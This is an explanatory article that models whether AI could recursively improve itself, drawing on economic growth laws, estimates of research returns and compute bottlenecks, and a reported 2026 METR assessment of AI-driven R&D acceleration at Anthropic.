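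Grace also questions the argument about effort. Optimization power increases in all kinds of projects without any of them growing large enough to rival the rest of the world. She uses Google to show how far away the crossover can be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, its own employees benefit too, but they might spend only 0.5% of their working time searching. The company would then save 0.05% of its labour, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Google would have to improve almost everything its employees do before the feedback had much effect. When Grace looked for evidence that more money speeds up a technology, she chose renewable energy, whose public funding had risen steeply around 1980. The increase had little apparent effect on the measures of progress she found.

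One technology is a small sample, as she says. Her point about the internet looks stronger now than when she made it, because developers train current models on enormous amounts of text long before the models can do a researcher's job. But her objection doesn't rule out the crossover. AI systems may come to do most AI research without any sudden drop in recalcitrance, and what happens then depends on how quickly the research gets harder.

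### A growth law from economics

Bostrom's equation has no rule for how recalcitrance changes as a system improves. Economists had been working on a similar problem, because they wanted to know how new ideas produce economic growth. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed the growth law on which several recent models of self-improvement build. Ord writes it like this:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The two exponents describe what goes wrong:

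- **λ (lambda)** allows for researchers getting in one another's way. It is at most 1, and a lower value means more duplicated work and more trouble with coordination. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
- **β (beta)** allows for ideas getting harder to find once people have taken the easy ones. If β is 0.4, then each time technology doubles, the same researchers improve it at a percentage rate about 24% lower than before.

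With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, technology grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of the past to population growth. Michael Kremer had found a stronger version of this feedback in 1993. Over roughly a million years, larger populations grew at faster rates, in a pattern that fitted a curve that goes to infinity in finite time. Ord cites both as cases where the important feedback works through the number of people available to have ideas.

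AI could close that loop much more tightly. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and let C be the amount of compute available to run it. If AI systems can do research as well as people can and do all of it, the amount of research labour is

L = CA

A company that doubles the efficiency of its software can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

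dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, k, and the law becomes dA/dt = kA^r, where the returns exponent r equals 1 + λ − β. This exponent is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, meaning the extra researchers from each doubling more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. An explosion is therefore possible even though the law includes two kinds of diminishing returns.

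Solving the equation shows that each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. These values are only illustrations, and researchers disagree about the real ones. The table below assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

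| r | 2 doublings (4 times) | 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) | 20 doublings (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.1 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 1.9 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 times the length of the first, so the equation gives infinite efficiency before the end of the eighth year. At r = 0.8, efficiency keeps rising, but only roughly as the fifth power of time, so it falls further and further behind an exponential. Growth still slows much less sharply than in the example from Chalmers, where each gain was half the previous one and intelligence never rose more than 21%.

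The column for two doublings shows that an explosion could be hard to recognise early. After efficiency has quadrupled, the fading case and the explosive one are only about three months apart, and normal variation in the pace of research could easily hide that difference.

### When improvement comes in generations

Every value of r above 1 takes the curve to infinity in finite time, even 1.001. Ord shows that this is partly a consequence of choosing a power of A for the equation. Other formulas give growth that is faster than exponential and still finite at every date. His simplest example is

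dA/dt = A log A

Here the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A itself grows faster than exponentially, but it never reaches a vertical asymptote (a date at which the curve goes straight up). The formula could describe a community of A researchers who pick up ideas from one another, so that each one's productivity rises slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred it to the explosive formulas because it avoids infinity. Ord regards such growth as possible but delicate, since any crowding or shortage of ideas could push it below this rate.

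His larger objection is to the equation's use of continuous time, in which each tiny gain immediately starts helping to produce the next. A company has to finish a round of work, such as training a new model, before it benefits. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. The continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. If the AI instead adds A² once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. A grows very fast but is finite on every date, because only finitely many rounds have happened by then and each adds a finite amount. This is true whatever formula sets the size of the gains, as long as the rounds stay the same length.

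To reach infinity in finite time, the AI must fit infinitely many rounds into that time. Ord proves that this requires the generation times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, and A to grow without bound. He calls the requirement on timing the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps. Large gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite, and there is no asymptote even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total is finite, and adding as little as 1/n to A in the nth round is enough to produce an asymptote.

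Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published a model in 1985 that satisfies both requirements. It works like the one in Yudkowsky's later essay. Researchers that are themselves AIs keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on, and the doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, which adds up to four years.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, found in 1999 and 2003 that infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time even if computer speed does not double each round. Ord reports that it is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first. If the first round takes two years, all the rounds together then take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit, with a thousand generations taking about 15 years and a million about 29.

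In both models, the rounds can become arbitrarily short. Suppose instead that no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months, because somebody still has to manufacture the chips. The doublings then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, and 3 months each from then on. At year four, when the original model reaches infinity, speed has risen 32-fold. By year five it has risen 512-fold, and by year ten more than 500 million-fold. Growth has settled into an exponential that multiplies speed by 16 every year. Without the feedback, speed would double every two years and take ten years to rise 32-fold.

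Ord thinks some minimum generation time is very likely. A loop that improves AI takes decades if it involves replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months if it involves a better training method, and seconds if it only changes the software around a model. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI capable, so an AI that kept rewriting the software around an unchanged model would probably soon run out of improvements.

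He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. Human research first produces ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth continues at a new, much faster exponential rate. It then levels off as the AI approaches some ceiling. The equations that lead to infinity could describe the middle of this process quite well and still be wrong about the end.

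None of this makes self-improvement safe. If AI made research ten times faster and then never sped it up further, growth would have no asymptote, but each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress, and society would have a tenth of the time to respond.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

Applying Jones's law to AI depends on treating A as efficiency. When A doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, each as smart as before. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and says that a model of an intelligence explosion is still missing.

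The best-developed mathematics describes adding more minds of the same quality, which Yudkowsky considered the least important form of self-improvement. This makes the equations awkward to use in support of the original argument. He ranked the number of minds below their size and speed, and put their quality above all three. He thought that no number of chimpanzees could do the work of a human scientist, and that ten times as many researchers with brains a fifth of the size would probably achieve no more on most problems.

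Ord treats the labour explosion as something like a lower bound, because AIs doing research could also work on becoming smarter, and presumably would whenever that helped more than becoming cheaper to run. But current models have made much of their recent progress on problems where a program can check the answer. Where answers can't be scored cleanly, a model might stop improving however much computing power it has. Efficiency could then go to infinity in an equation while the AI remained worse than people at important kinds of work.

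Replacing efficiency with intelligence in the equation would require a scale for intelligence, and there is no agreed one. Even for chess, the choice of scale changes the shape of the curve. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. The choice of scale can therefore determine whether AI progress is faster than exponential. It usually does not affect whether progress reaches infinity, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

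Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a machine's average time between failures becomes infinite, the machine has stopped failing. Ord puts the best-known measure of AI progress in roughly this category. It comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to have about a 50% chance of completing it. An infinite value would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in the test, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

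Under the simple growth law, A also keeps rising forever for any fixed r, whether slowly or quickly. Real systems could level off because silicon chips or neural networks have reached their best possible form, or because the training data lacks what a skill requires. A weakness in a system's original design could also stall it much earlier. A loop might run explosively for a while and still stop short of superintelligence. The law does not predict where that would happen. It also counts compute only as a means of running AI researchers and does not separately account for the experiments they need to run.

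Early measurements cannot settle whether growth will reach an asymptote, because in Ord's analysis that depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress. A period of increasing returns is therefore evidence for an explosion, but not proof that one is under way. Suppose some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the economists' simple model, this would look like a curve reaching infinity at a finite date. But if the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and remain finite on every date. Ord suggests it may be worth requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

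## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The growth law does not determine whether the extra research labour from each improvement would make up for ideas getting harder to find. Critics of Yudkowsky and Bostrom have given general reasons to think it would not, and economists have tried to measure both effects. Their estimates for software fall above and below the break-even threshold, many of them close to it. Even if ideas stay easy to find, a shortage of chips for experiments could stall self-improvement.

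### Objections in principle

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence depends not only on a brain but also on a body, an upbringing and the kind of inherited culture that Boyd and colleagues describe. People with extremely high IQs rarely achieve extraordinary things, which suggested to him that their circumstances usually limit them before their brains do. He expected circumstances to limit a much cleverer machine in the same way.

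Chollet also argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better methods for making further discoveries. Yet in his view science advances at a roughly steady pace, while the effort that goes into it grows exponentially.

Yudkowsky replied the following month that a mind can go far beyond the surroundings that shaped it, since human brains evolved for life on the savannah and people have still travelled to the Moon. He had already answered the argument about science in his 2013 paper, where he argued that scientists, unlike an AI, cannot use their discoveries to improve their own brains. He also argued that progress that looks steady on one scale can be exponential on another, as with the ratings of chess programs.

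Chollet's argument that intelligence depends on its surroundings counts against the idea that a machine could become superintelligent by thinking in isolation. It is a weaker objection to a company's AI becoming superintelligent, because that AI can read what people have written, run experiments and earn money to pay for more experiments.

Benthall (2015) makes a more technical version of the objection in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. He starts from the case of Bostrom's equation in which rising recalcitrance keeps growth linear. He then asks how hard it would be for a machine to get better at prediction, since hacking, persuasion and many other useful skills depend on it.

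Benthall models the machine as an ideal statistical reasoner. It begins with a prior, a set of beliefs about which explanations are likely, and updates it as data comes in. The machine could make its calculations more accurate until they were exact, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose a better prior, because by definition the prior contains whatever the machine has not learned from data. Its remaining option is better data, which it has to get from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a machine could not improve very far by rewriting its own software, and that people who regulate hardware and data storage may matter more to AI risk than people who design algorithms. He doesn't claim to have ruled out an intelligence explosion, since he leaves open how hard it would be to obtain data and hardware.

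Benthall also doesn't estimate how close real systems are to his limits. Researchers have found large software improvements that amount to better priors. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matches its predecessor's performance with far less computation. And where a program can check answers, as in coding and mathematics, a model can produce some of its own training data. But researchers found the transformer by trying things out, which supports Benthall's larger point that a self-improving AI would have to test its ideas as well as think of them.

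The philosopher David Thorstad published the most systematic critique, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, in 2024. He thinks that an intelligence explosion needs very fast growth to continue for a very long time, and that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. He sees several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. A single slow step can hold up a whole process, however much the other steps improve. Chips face physical limits, and exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad finds the arguments that Chalmers and Bostrom gave for sustained growth much too weak to outweigh these reasons.

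His demand for evidence is fair, because neither Chalmers nor Bostrom measured anything. His other reasons are less conclusive. Physical limits would end an explosion eventually, but perhaps long after AI had passed human ability. The growth law already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find, and it can still produce an explosion if λ is larger than β, which can be determined only by measurement.

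### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Economists usually estimate the ratio of λ (the gain from adding researchers) to β (how quickly ideas get harder to find), because each is very difficult to measure alone. This ratio is the number of times technology doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. At a ratio of 0.5, one doubling of technology takes two doublings of effort. If AIs do all the research, progress accelerates when the ratio is above 1.

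Many papers call this ratio r, which makes it easy to confuse with the returns exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so they give the same threshold for an explosion, but they generally differ otherwise. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Under this law, the exponent stays below 2, while the ratio can be any size.

The best-known estimates concern the whole economy. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists concluded that they are. They calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. *Estimating Idea Production*, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), used the group's US figures, in which productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 and research effort by 5.15%, a ratio of about 0.27. Bloom's group had estimated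 0.32 by a more careful method. At a ratio of 0.32, the economy needs almost nine times the research effort to double its productivity, and a self-improvement loop would fade quickly.

Software seems to give better returns. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a chess program updated frequently since 2013. Each improvement lets it play at the same level with less computation, so its history gives a clean measure of efficiency. They also studied other kinds of software with sparser records. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, interprets their results across several areas as implying a ratio of about 1.25.

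Two papers from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, applied the ratio directly to self-improvement. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked in 2025 whether software progress alone could cause an explosion, with the number of chips fixed and AI doing all the research. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated in the same year how fast and how large such an explosion might be. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill also published estimates in 2025, for language models and computer vision. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, put these results side by side:

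| Estimate of λ/β | Area | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The figures are also less reliable than they look, because it is hard to decide what counts as research effort. For a chess program, one could count the people who work on the strongest programs, or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. The narrower group usually grows faster in a new field, and faster growth in research effort lowers the ratio.

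Counting only people causes the opposite error. If researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year, some of the progress credited to their work came from the chips. The ratio would then be too high for a loop in which the number of chips stays fixed. Erdil and colleagues mention this as an example of a factor researchers might miss. They also report that many data sets fit the growth law about as well if one assumes that research effort made no difference.

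#### More researchers or better ones

The ratio does not account for differences in quality between researchers, which Yudkowsky thought mattered more than their number. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. His own model divides AI research into many tasks, all of which must be done. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of computing power.

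In this model, an intelligence explosion requires AI efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with very little compute, but the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

Tadepalli estimates separate ratios for efficiency and capability. The computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4. This gives an efficiency ratio of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and assumes that AI takes over research tasks in order of length. Each doubling of that length would then automate about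 60% of the work that humans still do. His baseline capability ratio is 3.45, though the range again includes values below 1.

He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since he chose the distributions to cover the published evidence, which is noisy. The more useful result is that the outcome depended heavily on how fast efficiency improved. None of the slowest fifth of draws led to an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. He combined four estimates of efficiency progress, which range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

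Tadepalli acknowledges two large omissions in the model. It treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient, so it cannot represent an intelligence explosion that comes from superhuman insight. It also ignores the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

### Chips for experiments

A company with a million AI researchers and no more chips than before would soon have far more ideas than it could test. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, an economic measure of how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between researchers and experimental compute is above 1, they are substitutes, and careful thought can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarcer limits progress.

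The usual formula for research effort, with equal weight on both inputs, is

F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is experimental compute, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity. The table keeps K at 1 and increases L.

| Research labour | Effort when σ = 2 | Effort when σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 2.0 |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can only double the research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that when the elasticity is below 1, software alone can cause an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this condition fairly implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion.

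Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the two are substitutes, the companies should have increased compute per employee by a larger proportion than the change in relative prices. They did, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, well into the range where an intelligence explosion is possible.

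But leading models were also getting bigger. If researchers have to test ideas on models of nearly that size, each experiment uses more computation every year, and cheaper chips do not make experiments cheaper. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments at the scale of the leading models, and got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

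The same 27 company-years of data therefore support opposite conclusions, and neither estimate is very secure. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the first elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold. The second elasticity stayed close to zero or below it in all their checks, but it depends heavily on one assumption. They took from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of leading-scale experiments never changed.

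Choosing between the two versions would require knowing how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a researcher can learn what she needs from a model a thousandth of the size, she can run many more experiments on a fixed stock of chips.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt small experiments. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, removed its modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation. Their gains also overlapped, so together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as the older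 type of network, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains in training efficiency they could explain to two changes that become more valuable as models grow. The larger was the move from LSTMs, networks that read text one step at a time, to transformers. In their experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The other change corrected the rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. When they extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, 88% of which, on a logarithmic scale, came from the two changes.

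The same decade of research appears to have produced much smaller gains at small scale. For training runs of about 10^16 operations, the estimated improvement from algorithms is perhaps 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

The estimates of λ/β for language models rely on historical gains in efficiency. If many of those gains needed growing amounts of compute, a self-improvement loop running on a fixed number of chips would improve more slowly than the historical gains suggest. The best new methods would also be harder to find, because an idea that works well in large models can look unremarkable in a small test. That fits the version of Whitfill and Wu's calculation in which researchers need large experiments.

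Gundlach and colleagues also show that a rate of progress can depend on the baseline. In one example, every model in a series of ever-larger transformers has the same improvement, which doubles its efficiency. Their advantage over the older LSTM architecture grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Steady progress relative to an old method therefore doesn't guarantee that current methods are still improving.

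Their experiments stopped at models with 29 million parameters, so their results for 2023 budgets are extrapolated from far smaller models. They did not test the choice of training data, and they left out the reinforcement learning and longer reasoning that have driven much of the progress since 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more hopeful reading of the same history. Companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

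### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues try to reduce the whole question to one number that AI companies could measure. They define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI speeds up its own progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Whether this happens depends on three links in the loop:

- **From algorithms to capability.** Better algorithms make models more capable by some amount.
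- **From capability to research.** More capable models increase the amount of effective research effort.
- **From research to algorithms.** The extra research leads to further improvements in algorithms. This is the same kind of ratio as λ/β, with both people and compute counted as research effort.

Each of the three links has a strength, and the loop keeps accelerating on its own if the product of these strengths is above 1. An improvement then leads to a larger one after one trip round the loop.

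Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others, which could speed up progress for a while before it slows again. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computation in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computation, the run would become only twice as efficient. They cite an early sign of such limits, based on a single run, from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human work continued to produce improvements.

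An acceleration could also stay narrow if AI became extremely good at optimising algorithms without improving as much at the less clear-cut work that most of the economy depends on. However, better AI brings in revenue that pays for chips and data, which could relieve the bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues leave feedback loops that run through the economy out of their calculation because they are slower than loops that run through software.

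To put numbers on the condition, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Doubling the compute behind a model raises its score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of its algorithms does the same. They note that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, which gives the link from research to algorithms a strength of 1. The condition then requires each additional point on the index to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so under these assumptions Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

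The actual gain seems to be smaller. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the condition throughout would have required a roughly ninefold gain.

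Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration yet, though they describe the calculation as very rough. The 15% requirement is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. They assume a threefold gain per year, a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. They also cite an estimate of tenfold per year for the entire process of developing a model, which would lower the requirement to about 7% if everything else stayed the same, and the 9% gain would then be enough. The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues implies only about 2.1-fold per year, which raises the requirement to about 23%. Research effort is just as uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year,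 each unit of effort has achieved less than the calculation assumes, and the requirement is higher.

The 9% figure is based on employees' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain would lower the figure to about 4% per point. The 9% figure is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful for research, so the latest points may have added considerably more than the first ones. If so, the current figure could be close to 15% or higher.

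AI companies could narrow these ranges by publishing how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running their own models. For the compute bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive survey of research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both.

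## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues had to rely largely on what AI company staff said about their own productivity. On 5 November 2026, METR published a more direct estimate. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. This is the best outside evidence so far that recursive self-improvement is speeding up AI progress. However, people still direct the research, and much of the evidence is secret.

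### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length, says Anthropic showed them internal test scores, records of how efficient its training methods had become, figures for training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. They also interviewed key staff about 15 times. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

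For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means Anthropic made about as much progress on these tests in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to METR, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

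The result depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says that they finished training between July and October. METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 times that Anthropic had already estimated in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR's includes the newer models. As Zvi points out, the released models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Such a jump might just mean that Anthropic had trained one unusually large model, but the internal models' scores make that explanation less likely.

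METR's results also depended on the method, with ratios ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 as it varied the analysis. Epoch AI faced similar choices in an earlier study of whether AI progress in general had sped up, so it selected models in four ways and fitted eight kinds of growth curve to the results. It tried, for example, to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for a faster underlying rate of progress.

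When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. Anthropic may have accelerated more than its competitors. But METR also thinks Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, where reinforcement learning works best, so METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and accepts that the index may exaggerate the real improvement. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, could not get a clear account of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. If so, Anthropic's index is better than Epoch's at tracking the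 skills that a self-improvement loop needs first, but worse at tracking other skills.

METR is therefore less certain than its statistics alone would imply. It considers a doubling likely but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, and members of its team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

### Why METR credits AI

A faster rate of progress doesn't show what caused it. Growth in training compute, the obvious candidate, could explain the acceleration only if that growth had sped up, because Anthropic was already training its models on more and more compute before October 2025, and the old rate of progress includes the effect. METR examined the company's figures and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

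METR also considered hiring, new data and research breakthroughs as possible causes. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI found a faster trend after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, so they were already available for most of METR's comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025. Their arrival therefore can't easily explain a second acceleration a year later.

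METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and other causes account for the rest of the increase to 1.9. METR stresses that the 80% is very uncertain. It is a judgement based on which explanations seemed to fit the internal records, since no experiment could compare Anthropic with an identical company that didn't use AI.

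Readers cannot fully check that judgement. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR could still publish its conclusions and say which of them depended on missing material. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

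Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. His reason for secrecy is plausible, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether METR overlooked another cause.

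METR's independence helps somewhat. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, had commercial reasons to appear fast and regulatory reasons to appear careful.

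METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This may matter more to the argument about an intelligence explosion than the doubling itself, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates gave opposite answers about experimental compute. But METR changed its view several times as it received more information, and it has little confidence in its conclusion. Anthropic also redacted this part of the analysis.

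### Assistance, leadership and autonomy

Most of the speedup comes from people working with AI. METR found that AI working on its own does not yet make highly significant contributions to model training, but saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

Anthropic tries to track that change with its R&D Automation Index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", Claude completes most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, and people oversee it. AL4 work made up 26% of the R&D that Anthropic measured in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but no area had reached AL5.

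The change in six months is striking, but the 26% figure doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did that 26% of the work instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Much of the benefit probably comes from the larger share of work in which Claude only assists. The index also depends on judgements about who led each task, and Anthropic used its own models to make them. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risks of having AI evaluate AI's work.

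OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had still needed to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

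Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which the company would reach if AI let it make two years of progress in one year. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In its August 2026 risk report, it said it did not believe it had reached this threshold.

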